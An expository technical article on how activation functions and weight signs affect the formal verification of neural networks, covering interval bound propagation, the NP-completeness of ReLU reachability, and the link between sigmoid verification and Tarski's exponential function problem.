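# How sigmoid activations and non-negative weights affect neural-network verification

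## What verifying a network means, and where activations and weight signs enter

Neural network verification uses formal methods, the part of computer science that proves programs correct, to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Unlike testing, which checks inputs one at a time, a proof also covers inputs that nobody has tried. Two features of a network's design strongly affect how hard the proof is. One is the activation function, the fixed curve that each artificial neuron applies to its input. The other is the signs of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

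Verification requires a precise statement to prove. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) notes that it is extremely hard to specify when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. Verification therefore deals with narrower properties. For example, a lender may require that a loan decision stay the same when only the applicant's gender changes, or an engineer may require that a small network always agree with the large one it replaces. Most of the methods below concern robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input do not change its classification.

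### Networks, boxes and margins

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, adds a list of constants b (the biases) and applies an activation function f to every entry of the result:

x ↦ f(Wx + b)

Each entry of a layer's output is the value of one neuron, and that output is the input of the next layer. In a classifier, the last layer usually has no activation. It produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

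Three activation functions matter most here:

- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- sigmoid: σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))
- tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z))

ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh from −1 to 1. Both are S-shaped, as is the arctangent, with a convex part to the left of zero and a concave part to the right. All four functions are non-decreasing, meaning that a larger input never gives a smaller output.

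Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, illustrate a failure of robustness with a picture of a dog. After a perturbation of at most 0.05 per input value, the network labels the picture an automobile with 62% probability, though a person still sees a dog. The set of allowed changes is an input box: each coordinate may move up or down by at most a radius ε, independently of the others. Two points of the box matter later: the lower corner, where every coordinate takes its lowest value, and the upper corner, where every coordinate takes its highest.

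To state robustness exactly, let c be the predicted class and j a rival class. The margin at an input x is the difference between the two scores, f_c(x) − f_j(x). As Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, formulate it, verification is a minimisation problem:

M(c, j) = minimum of f_c(x) − f_j(x) over all x in the box

If M(c, j) is positive for every rival j, no point of the box changes the classification.

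Searching for a bad input does not reliably find this minimum. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked a small image classifier with projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that most increases the network's error. At ε = 0.1, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, the worst image the attack found was still correctly classified as an "eight". An exhaustive search of the same box found an image that the network classified as a "two".

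### Exact and approximate verification

An exact verifier always proves either that the margin stays positive throughout the box or that some point in the box violates the requirement. An approximate verifier computes only a lower bound on the minimum margin. A positive bound proves that the network is robust. If the bound is zero or negative, the result is "unknown", because a counterexample may exist or the bound may be too loose. Much of the literature, including *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property. Exact verifiers are both sound and complete, while approximate verifiers are only sound.

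The activation function mainly affects exact verification. A ReLU neuron either passes its input through or outputs zero, so a ReLU network behaves linearly once each neuron's state is fixed, and a finite number of these linear cases covers the whole box. The number of cases can be enormous, and the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time. A sigmoid has no straight pieces, so no finite set of linear cases can reproduce it exactly.

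Current tools nevertheless work well on ReLU networks of moderate size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It combines fast approximate bounds with branch-and-bound, which splits an undecided problem into smaller ones and bounds each separately. Most of the contest's networks use ReLU, and the few with sigmoids mix them with other activations. Some tasks remain difficult even for image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks across six such networks, including 14.33% of the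 tasks for one of them.

These proofs usually apply to exact real-number arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds at every step. Li and colleagues note that researchers have exploited rounding errors to fool some complete verifiers. The 2026 contest reran the network on every submitted counterexample because rounding can change the answer close to the decision boundary.

Checking a network at a single radius reveals little about how robust it is, so many experiments report a certified bound, the largest ε for which a given method proves that the classification cannot change. This bound depends on the method as well as the network. According to Li and colleagues, even the tightest approximations that treat each ReLU neuron separately usually certify a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than exact verification does.

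In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) use bisection to find the certified bound for their method, CROWN. They pick a starting ε, compute bounds for every layer and check whether the lower bound on the margin is positive. If it is, they raise ε, and otherwise they lower it, until the remaining gap is small enough. Each rival class gives its own radius, and the smallest of these holds against all rivals. Every radius that passes the check is a valid guarantee, even if a looser approximation makes the search settle on a smaller radius.

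### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to bound a margin is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a lower and an upper value for each neuron through the network. Suppose the inputs of a layer lie in intervals with centres c and radii r. For the linear part of the layer, the rule that Gowal and colleagues give is

new centre = Wc + b, new radius = |W|r

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The reason is easy to see for one neuron. An input with a positive weight pushes the sum up most when it sits at the top of its interval, and an input with a negative weight does so at the bottom. In either case the contribution above the centre is the size of the weight times the radius.

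For an increasing activation, the output bounds are the function's values at the two ends of the input interval. This works for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, but fails for non-monotonic functions such as z², which equals 1 at both ends of [−1, 1] but drops to 0 in between. *Learning Quasi-LPV Models and Robust Control Invariant Sets with Reduced Conservativeness* (2025), a paper on control systems, restricts its use of IBP to monotonic activations for this reason and warns that methods for other activations may require a lot of computation.

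The whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes IBP as the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places it at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training. Certified training teaches a network to be robust in a way that a verifier can prove.

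Gowal and colleagues also tighten the last step. They subtract the weights of one score from those of the other and bound the margin directly, instead of bounding the two scores separately and subtracting the results. A hidden value with the same weight in both scores therefore cancels before any bounding. Because of the subtraction, the margin's weights can have either sign even when all the network's weights are non-negative.

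### What the signs do

Each step of IBP is exact for a single neuron. The bounds become loose because IBP treats the neurons in a layer as if they could vary independently, when they all depend on the same input. A network with one input x in [−1, 1] and two hidden sigmoid neurons can show this effect.

If both hidden neurons compute σ(x), each lies between σ(−1) ≈ 0.269 and σ(1) ≈ 0.731, an interval with centre 0.5 and radius 0.231. The output σ(x) − σ(x) is always 0, but IBP gives a centre of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and a radius of 0.231 + 0.231 = 0.462, so it returns about [−0.462, 0.462]. Reaching the upper end would require x = 1 for the first neuron and x = −1 for the second at the same time. For the output σ(x) + σ(x), IBP returns about [0.538, 1.462]. This bound is exact because both neurons are highest at x = 1 and lowest at x = −1.

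Two more outputs follow from reversing the sign of the weight into the second neuron:

| Output | True range | IBP range |
|---|---|---|
| σ(x) − σ(x) | {0} | [−0.462, 0.462] |
| σ(x) + σ(x) | [0.538, 1.462] | [0.538, 1.462] |
| σ(x) + σ(−x) | {1} | [0.538, 1.462] |
| σ(x) − σ(−x) | [−0.462, 0.462] | [−0.462, 0.462] |

The last row contains two negative weights, but IBP is still exact. In these examples, exactness depends on the product of the weights along each route from input to output. In the second and fourth rows, both products are positive, so the two contributions rise together. In the other rows, the products have opposite signs and the contributions cancel, which IBP cannot account for.

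Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, make the same point in matrices for networks without activations. For two layers and an input radius ε, the true output radius is |W₂W₁|ε, while IBP computes |W₂||W₁|ε. IBP's radius can exceed the true one because taking absolute values before multiplying prevents terms of opposite sign from cancelling. With non-negative weights, the two radii are equal. They also show a small ReLU classifier whose margin never falls below 0.3 over the box [−1, 1]². IBP's lower bound on that margin is −0.6, so IBP fails to prove that the network is robust.

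The loss carries over to certified bounds. Suppose a classifier has margin 0.3 + σ(x) − σ(x), computed with two separate hidden neurons, on a box of radius ε around 0. The margin is 0.3 everywhere, so the classification never changes. Bisection with IBP fails to certify ε = 1, where the lower bound is 0.3 − 0.462 = −0.162. It succeeds at 0.5, fails at 0.75 and settles at about 0.619, a limit due entirely to the method.

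Replacing the sigmoids with ReLUs does not help, since IBP encloses ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) in [−1, 1] although the true value is 0. For any increasing activation, whether cancellation is possible under IBP depends on the pattern of weight signs. When every weight is non-negative, each neuron's lower bound depends only on the lower bounds of earlier neurons, which reduces some verification questions to two evaluations of the network.

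### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation keeps some of the information that IBP discards. It replaces each activation with two straight lines, one above the curve and one below it over the interval that the neuron's input can occupy. Working backwards from the output, the verifier substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has two linear functions of the original input, one above the network's output and one below it. The extreme values of these functions over a box can be computed directly. Weight signs determine which line the verifier uses at each substitution. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line for a neuron with a positive weight and the lower line for a neuron with a negative weight.

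On [−1, 1], the lines 0.231x + 0.507 and 0.231x + 0.493 enclose the sigmoid (coefficients rounded to three places). For σ(x) − σ(x), the terms in x cancel, and the bounds shrink from ±0.462 with IBP to about ±0.014. But for σ(x) + σ(x), the same lines give about [0.524, 1.476], which is slightly wider than the exact range that IBP gives. Lines that touch the curve at the ends of the interval would remove that error, so the best choice of lines depends on the weights around the neuron.

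### Three meanings of "monotone"

The word "monotone" has three uses in this literature. An activation is monotone if it is increasing, as ReLU and the sigmoid are. This implies little about the whole network. For example, σ(2x) − σ(x) uses only increasing activations, yet it rises from 0 at x = 0 to about 0.150 at x = 1, then falls to about 0.045 at x = 3.

A network is monotone if its output never falls when any input rises, possibly after flipping the sign of some inputs. A network with non-negative weights and increasing activations is monotone whatever the signs of its biases, because each layer preserves the order of its inputs. A monotone network can also have negative weights. One of Bollig's examples is a ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂) as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). It is monotone because the maximum of two numbers never falls when either of them rises.

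The third use comes from convex analysis. *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (Winston and Kolter, 2020) studies networks whose output is the fixed point of a repeated layer, and constrains the weight matrix as a whole so that exactly one fixed point exists. This is a separate subject because the condition requires a certain operator to be monotone, but does not require the output to rise with the input or the individual weights to be non-negative.

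The cases to compare differ in their activation and in the signs of their weights. Ordinary ReLU and sigmoid networks have weights of both signs, and each has a non-negative counterpart. Other designs apply the non-negativity constraint more selectively: malware detectors whose score cannot fall when an attacker adds content, networks built as the difference of two monotone parts, and ordinary networks that training pushes towards sign patterns with little cancellation. The comparison covers whether an exact answer is available, how much computation it takes, how close approximate methods come to it, and how much accuracy a network loses when its weights are constrained.

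## Exact verification of ReLU networks with weights of both signs

The ordinary ReLU network, with positive and negative weights, is the baseline for the other network classes. Verifying such a network exactly means searching through the on/off states of its neurons.

### One linear program per on/off pattern

Write s for the weighted sum that enters a ReLU neuron, bias included, and y for the neuron's output. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, split the neuron's behaviour into two cases:

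- on: s ≥ 0 and y = s
- off: s ≤ 0 and y = 0

Both cases contain only linear equations and inequalities, so fixing every neuron's state turns the network, the input box and the condition on the output into a linear program, the problem of finding values that satisfy a list of linear constraints. Algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A network with k ReLUs has at most 2^k on/off patterns, so a verifier that solves one linear program per pattern always reaches the right answer.

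Take the margin 0.3 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], computed with two separate neurons, for which IBP gives a lower bound of −0.7. The four patterns give:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs with this pattern | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.3 |
| off | off | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0.3 |
| on | off | x = 0 | 0.3 |
| off | on | x = 0 | 0.3 |

Each linear program uses the same x for both neurons, so the two contributions cancel as they should.

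A verifier rarely has to check every pattern. In this example, it can split on only the first neuron. If that neuron is on, then x ≥ 0, so the second neuron is on too and the margin is 0.3 + x − x = 0.3. If it is off, then x ≤ 0 and both neurons output zero, so the margin is again 0.3. Branch-and-bound applies the same idea to large networks. When the lower bound on the margin for a partial pattern is positive, the verifier discards every full pattern that extends it.

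Many neurons need no split because their sum s stays on one side of zero throughout the box. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built a contest benchmark, Relusplitter, that reduces this advantage. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tool rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but fewer of its neurons have a fixed state, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### Both states in one set of constraints

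A verifier can also leave the choice of state to a general-purpose solver. Suppose that s always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺ when the input is in the box. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe one ReLU with an extra variable t ≥ 0 and a switch z that must be 0 or 1:

s = y − t, y ≥ 0, t ≥ 0

y ≤ M⁺(1 − z), t ≤ M⁻z

If z = 0, then t = 0 and y = s, so the neuron is on. If z = 1, then y = 0 and s = −t, so the neuron is off. With one binary variable z per ReLU, the problem becomes a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers (a mixed-integer linear program). The contest winner α,β-CROWN uses this formulation for smaller networks.

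The encoding requires finite values for M⁻ and M⁺, which an input box guarantees and IBP can compute. Any valid values give a correct answer, but tight ones shorten the search. Solvers typically start by letting z take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then allow every y that is at least 0, at least s and at most

M⁺(s + M⁻)/(M⁺ + M⁻)

For s between −2 and 3, the relaxation permits an output of up to 1.2 at s = 0, where the true output is 0. If IBP had returned the looser interval from −20 to 30, the relaxation would permit up to 12. The solver has to remove this error by fixing switches, so the exact search takes longer when IBP misses cancellation in early layers.

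### NP-completeness and its repaired proof

Complexity theorists treat verification as a reachability problem. Given a network and linear constraints on its input and output, the problem is to decide whether some allowed input produces an allowed output. For robustness, the input constraints describe the box, and the output constraint requires another class to score at least as high as the predicted class, so any input that satisfies them all is a counterexample.

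Katz and colleagues (2017), who introduced the verifier Reluplex, claimed that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that it is in NP, so every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and that it is NP-hard, so every other problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently. Sälzer and Lange found a flaw in the proof of each part, but they see no reason to doubt the claim itself.

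To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate and ran the network to check it. However, they did not bound the counterexample's length, and if every counterexample had an enormous number of digits, writing one down would take too long. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs as the certificate, which needs one bit per ReLU, and check it by solving the linear program that remains once the pattern is fixed. This also gives the missing bound, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution of polynomial size.

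The same argument applies to every activation made of finitely many straight pieces, but not to the sigmoid. Whether any exact algorithm exists for verifying sigmoid networks is a separate question.

According to Bollig, the opposite question, whether a ReLU network is safe on every allowed input, is coNP-complete. A failure has a short certificate, but no kind of short certificate is known to exist for every safe network.

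### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

The proof of hardness starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Bollig's example has four variables and three clauses:

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄)

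The reduction represents false by 0 and true by 1, and assembles a network from four small parts, or gadgets:

| Gadget | Function | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| not | 1 − x | swaps 0 and 1 |
| or | 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) | gives 0 if all three inputs are 0, otherwise 1 |
| and | x₁ + … + x_m | equals m only if all m clauses give 1 |
| bool | ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ | equals 0 only if x is 0 or 1 |

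For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), every clause gives 1 and the "and" gadget outputs 3, so this input satisfies the formula. For (0, 0, 0, 0), the sum inside the first clause's ReLU is 1, so that clause gives 1 − 1 = 0 and the total is only 2.

The bool gadget is necessary because a network accepts fractions as well as 0 and 1, and a list of linear inequalities cannot exclude the fractions while allowing both 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues used a different version, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), with a small constant ε. Sälzer and Lange note that when ε is at most ½, the output of this version lies between 0 and ε for every x in [0, 1]. Katz and colleagues had claimed that, for x in [0, 1], the output lies in that range exactly when x is within ε of 0 or 1, but at x = 2ε the output is 0.

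This error breaks the reduction. If every variable equals ½, the three literals in each clause sum to 1.5, so the clause's ReLU receives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and outputs 0. Every clause then gives 1, and even a contradictory formula appears satisfiable. The corrected gadget equals |x − ½| − ½, which is −½ at x = ½ and 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues repaired this half differently in an extended version of their paper, but left the gap in the other half.

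### One hidden layer is enough

Sälzer and Lange then merge the gadgets into a network with a single hidden layer and one output. For n variables and m clauses, it computes

y = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − aⱼ − bⱼ − cⱼ)

where aⱼ, bⱼ and cⱼ are the three entries of clause j, each either a variable x or its negation 1 − x. Every input ranges over [0, 1]. The first sum reaches its maximum, n/2, only when every xᵢ is 0 or 1, and the second sum subtracts something whenever such a choice leaves a clause false. The output therefore reaches n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Bollig's example needs 2·4 + 3 = 11 hidden neurons, and the target output is 2.

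This is a standard robustness question over the input box with centre ½ and radius ½. If one class has the constant score n/2 and its rival has the score y, the margin n/2 − y stays positive over the box exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. IBP cannot distinguish satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones, because it treats ReLU(½ − x) and ReLU(x − ½) as if both could equal ½ at once. Its lower bound on the margin is therefore −n/2 for every formula with n variables.

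Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used similar gadgets to create a contest benchmark from 100 random formulas, half of them satisfiable. Its networks have one hidden layer and represent formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Because the correct answers are known, the benchmark can reveal when a verifier is wrong.

### Where the proof uses negative weights

The "and" gadget uses only positive weights. The "or" gadget computes the smaller of 1 and x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Its weights into and out of the ReLU are negative, so the product of the weights along each path is positive and the output never falls when an input rises.

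The other two gadgets are not monotone in this sense. The output of "not" falls as its input rises, and the output of "bool" first falls and then rises. No network with non-negative weights and increasing activations can compute either function. This reduction therefore does not work for such networks, although some questions about non-negative networks remain hard for other reasons.

In another of Sälzer and Lange's constructions, the only ReLUs are those in the bool gadgets, each with a single input, and the problem is still NP-hard. The network adds up the entries of each clause, and the output constraints require each total to be at least 1. The problem is hard because the gadget's V-shaped curve forces each input to one of two separate values. Producing that curve requires x to enter one ReLU with a positive weight and another with a negative weight.

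Restricting the sizes of the weights does not remove the difficulty. Sälzer and Lange prove that reachability stays NP-hard when every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, for any fixed positive rational numbers c and d. In place of the bool gadget, they use

d − c·ReLU(−cx) − c·ReLU(dx)

which equals 0 only at x = −d/c² and x = 1/c. These two values stand for false and true. With c = d = 1, the gadget is 1 − |x|, and the two values are −1 and 1. This construction has eight layers, counting input and output, so it is a separate result from the one with a single hidden layer. If the constraints may link several inputs, even the weight 0 is unnecessary, and −c and c suffice.

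So a single negative value is enough for hardness, however close to zero. But the theorem allows inputs of any size. With c = 0.001 and d = 1, the gadget's two values are −1,000,000 and 1,000, far outside any box that represents a small change to a picture. The result leaves open whether very small negative weights make verification easier on a small box.

### What exact verifiers can handle

Reachability can be solved in polynomial time under either of two restrictions, whatever the signs of the weights. Bollig notes that if the network has no ReLUs, the problem is a single linear program. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem also takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit while the rest of the network grows, because this limits the number of activation patterns. With ten ReLUs, for example, there are at most 1,024 patterns, each requiring one linear program.

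Practical networks have far more. The ACAS Xu networks, which issue turn advisories to help aircraft avoid collisions, have 300 ReLUs each, or up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. When researchers first verified them, some tasks took days and others never finished. In the 2026 contest, three verifiers settled all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds each. They could do this only because they ruled out almost all patterns without examining them.

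Ladner and colleagues report these results for α,β-CROWN on three sets of ReLU networks:

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Fully connected image classifiers (CORA benchmark) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 84.4% |
| Convolutional image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Of the 152 tasks settled in the CORA set, 127 ended with a counterexample and 25 with a proof. The CIFAR-100 set leaves out every task that the approximate method CROWN can prove alone, so its 80% is a success rate on harder cases.

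*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same sizes for these networks a year earlier. That year, the α,β-CROWN team added a way to discard parts of a subproblem already proved safe. This more than halved the total running time on one class of control problems.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. For the 2026 contest, Konstantin Kaulen selected 60 tasks on the six image classifiers with certified training described earlier, deliberately including some on which α,β-CROWN had run out of time. α,β-CROWN again had the best result, solving 38 of the 60.

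## Exact verification of sigmoid networks

ReLU networks can be checked exactly by splitting each ReLU into its on and off cases, since it is linear in both. This does not work for sigmoids, which have no straight pieces. When Isac, Zohar and colleagues wrote *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), they knew of no algorithm that always finishes with the correct answer on networks with smooth activations. Whether one can exist depends on the exponential function problem, an old problem in logic.

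### A sigmoid query as a formula

It is still possible to write the exact question down. Let s be the weighted sum that enters a sigmoid neuron and y the neuron's output. Since σ(s) = e^s/(e^s + 1), the statement y = σ(s) is equivalent to

(e^s + 1)·y = e^s

A verifier can write one such equation for each neuron, then add the linear equations for the weighted sums, the inequalities for the input box and the condition that describes a failure. Any solution to the combined system is a counterexample.

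Take the margin 0.3 + σ(x) − σ(x) on [−1, 1], computed with two separate neurons. The query asks for numbers x, y₁ and y₂ with

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, (e^x + 1)y₁ = e^x, (e^x + 1)y₂ = e^x, 0.3 + y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives (e^x + 1)(y₁ − y₂) = 0. Because e^x + 1 is positive, y₁ = y₂, so the margin is 0.3 and the query has no solution. This proof is exact and needs no case split, but it depends on spotting a trick, and a verifier needs a method that works for every formula of this kind.

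### Tarski's problem and Schanuel's conjecture

Such a method exists for statements without the exponential function. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can determine whether any statement about real numbers is true if the statement is built from 0, 1, variables, addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". An example is "There exists an x with x² = 2". Logicians call a class of statements decidable if an algorithm can determine whether each statement in it is true.

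In the 1950s, Tarski also asked whether the statements remain decidable when they may contain e^x. This question is known as Tarski's exponential function problem. Adding a function can destroy decidability. Sine does so because its evenly spaced zeros allow formulas to describe the whole numbers, whose arithmetic is undecidable. In lecture notes from April 2026, Bollig still lists the status of Tarski's problem as unknown.

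A conjecture in number theory would settle it. Take n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, none of which is a sum of rational multiples of the others (for n = 1, any number except 0). Schanuel's conjecture states that among the 2n numbers

z₁, …, zₙ, e^z₁, …, e^zₙ

there are at least n that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients links, apart from trivial ones such as 0 = 0. For the single number 1, this means that e solves no such equation, which Charles Hermite proved in 1873. For the two numbers 1 and e, it means that no such equation links e and e^e.

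Expressions like e^e arise in networks with more than one hidden layer. At the input x = 1, a sigmoid neuron outputs e/(e + 1), and a neuron in the next layer applies the exponential function to a number that already contains e. Computing two such outputs to more and more digits will eventually reveal any difference between them, but it can't prove that they are equal. Schanuel's conjecture, if true, would rule out coincidental equalities, leaving only those that follow from algebra.

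If the conjecture is true, statements with e^x are decidable. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) used this in *Verisig* to show that verifying sigmoid networks with rational weights would then be decidable too. A proof of the conjecture would answer Tarski's question, so the entry in Bollig's notes implies that neither was settled by April 2026.

### The equivalence theorem

Isac and colleagues proved the converse for a family of networks whose activations may include ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the less common NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + ReLU(x)). An algorithm that verifies all such networks exists if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer.

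Translating a network into a formula is the easy part of exact verification. The equation above describes the sigmoid. For tanh the equation is (e^s + e^(−s))·y = e^s − e^(−s), and for NLReLU it is e^y = 1 + ReLU(s), where the on/off cases describe the ReLU. An algorithm that decides formulas with e^x can then answer any query about the network.

For the converse, Isac and colleagues suppose that a perfect verifier exists and use it to decide formulas:

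1. A verification query asks only whether certain values exist, while a general formula can alternate between "for all" and "there exists". Every formula with e^x has an equivalent that uses only "there exists", but Isac and colleagues know of no general way to find it. They therefore replace e^x with the function e^(1/(1+x²)). Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had shown that for this function the equivalent can be computed, and that deciding these formulas is enough to decide all formulas with e^x.
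2. The activations produce the natural logarithm. For x ≥ 1, ln x = NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x). The inverse functions need no new activation, because the query can introduce an unknown a and require σ(a) = x.
3. Logarithms produce multiplication. For positive numbers, c = a·b holds exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b, and separate cases cover zero and negative numbers.
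4. The equation y = e^(1/(1+x²)) becomes ln y · (x² + 1) = 1, which uses only logarithms and products.

For example, at x = 0.5, the identity in step 2 gives 0 − 1.099 + 0.405 ≈ −0.693, which is ln 0.5 to three decimals. Bollig proves a version for specifications that may alternate between "for all" and "there exists", which makes step 1 unnecessary.

The queries in this proof are more general than robustness queries. Their variables can range over all real numbers, and conditions such as σ(a) = x tie an input exactly to an output. The theorem therefore does not show that checking robustness within a small box around an image is as hard as Tarski's problem.

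### Networks with sigmoids alone

The theorem still implies that a positive answer to Tarski's problem would make networks that use only sigmoids verifiable. The proof of the converse also uses tanh and NLReLU. A sigmoid network can compute tanh, since tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, but it cannot compute NLReLU. Isac and colleagues name removing NLReLU from the proof as future work.

*Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) studies whether some choice of weights brings a network's error below a given threshold. With only sigmoid and identity neurons, an algorithm for this training problem exists exactly when Tarski's problem has a positive answer. In training, unknown weights multiply unknown neuron values, so products are already available and e^x can be expressed as σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)). In verification, the weights are fixed, so products have to be constructed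 within the query.

A short calculation suggests that sigmoids can do this without NLReLU. Let a be the number with σ(a) = 1/3, and write q = σ(x) and p = σ(x + a). Then p = q/(2 − q), so

(1 + p)/2 = 1/(2 − q)

Sigmoids and linear equations can thus compute the reciprocal of any number between 1 and 2. Reciprocals yield squares, because 1/z − 1/(z + h) = h/(z² + hz). Squares yield products, because 2ab = (a + b)² − a² − b². Scaling extends this to products of numbers in any fixed range. The published theorem does not include this case, but the difficulty probably does not come from NLReLU.

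### Hardness by activation function

Decidability concerns whether an algorithm exists at all. A separate question is how much work the problem requires at a minimum. Wurm (2023), in *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks*, classified the reachability problem by activation function:

| Activation | Complexity of reachability |
|---|---|
| Piecewise linear with rational coefficients, but not linear | NP-complete |
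| Almost any suitable non-linear function, including those continuous on an interval | NP-hard |
| Any non-linear polynomial, such as z² | ∃ℝ-complete |
| The exponential function and various sigmoidal functions | ∃ℝ-hard |

The class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, contains every problem that reduces in polynomial time to deciding whether some real numbers satisfy a given combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. It includes NP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

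Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024) note in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* that NP and ∃ℝ have not been proved different, although researchers usually consider it unlikely that they are equal. If they differ, exact queries for the sigmoidal functions in the last row have no short certificates like the on/off patterns of ReLU networks. The "hard" entries are only lower bounds, so they do not show that an algorithm exists for sigmoid networks. They do not rule one out either, because every problem in ∃ℝ is decidable.

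A small gadget shows why sigmoid networks are at least NP-hard. For x ≥ 0, the equation

σ(x) = ½ + x/5

has exactly two solutions, x = 0 and x ≈ 1.776, because the curve starts out steeper than the line and then flattens. The equation can therefore do the work of the bool gadget in the ReLU reduction, with 0 for false and 1.776 for true. Since the second value is not a fraction, the query obtains it from an extra input t that satisfies the same equation and t ≥ 1. "Not x" becomes t − x, and a clause is true when its three entries add up to at least t.

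As in the ReLU version, each input contributes to an output positively through σ(x) and negatively through −x/5. The difference σ(x) − x/5 first rises and then falls, so a non-negative network cannot compute it.

### One hidden layer

Ivanov and colleagues found that sigmoid networks with one hidden layer can be verified exactly without solving Tarski's problem or assuming Schanuel's conjecture. These networks apply the exponential function only to weighted sums of the inputs, so a change of variables can remove it.

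The function σ(2x) − σ(x) illustrates the method. Suppose the question is whether it reaches 0.2 for some x between 0 and ln 10. With z = e^(−x), the function becomes

1/(1 + z²) − 1/(1 + z), with z between 0.1 and 1

Multiplying out the denominators turns the question into whether z³ + 6z² − 4z + 1 ≤ 0 for some such z. The smallest value of this polynomial on the interval is about 0.37, so the answer is no. With several inputs, each input gets its own variable z, and the resulting formula can be decided by Tarski's algorithm for formulas without e^x.

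The theorem requires e^b to be rational for every bias b in the hidden layer, and a similar condition applies to the edges of the input box. Since e^b is irrational for every rational b except 0, an ordinary bias such as 0.1 does not qualify. Ivanov and colleagues call the assumption mild because a tiny change to the parameters can satisfy it. For example, ln 1.105 ≈ 0.09985 could replace 0.1, though the verifier's exact answer would then apply to the slightly changed network.

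The method works only for networks with one hidden layer. A second layer applies the exponential function to the outputs of other sigmoids, and no such substitution removes that exponential.

### Verisig: sigmoids as differential equations

For deeper networks, Ivanov and colleagues built a practical tool, Verisig, on a different property of the sigmoid. Its slope depends only on its own value:

σ′(x) = σ(x)·(1 − σ(x))

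To calculate σ(x) for a fixed x, let g(t) = σ(tx), with t treated as time. For every x, g starts at ½ when t = 0, follows the differential equation g′ = x·g·(1 − g), and reaches σ(x) at t = 1. The right-hand side of the equation is a polynomial, so this describes σ(x) without using the exponential function.

Verisig runs this process for all neurons in a layer at once. At t = 1 it applies the next layer's weights and biases, resets the clock and starts again. The result is a hybrid system, a model that combines continuous change with discrete jumps. Engineers already use such models for cars and aircraft, so Verisig can combine the network with a model of the machine the network controls and verify both together.

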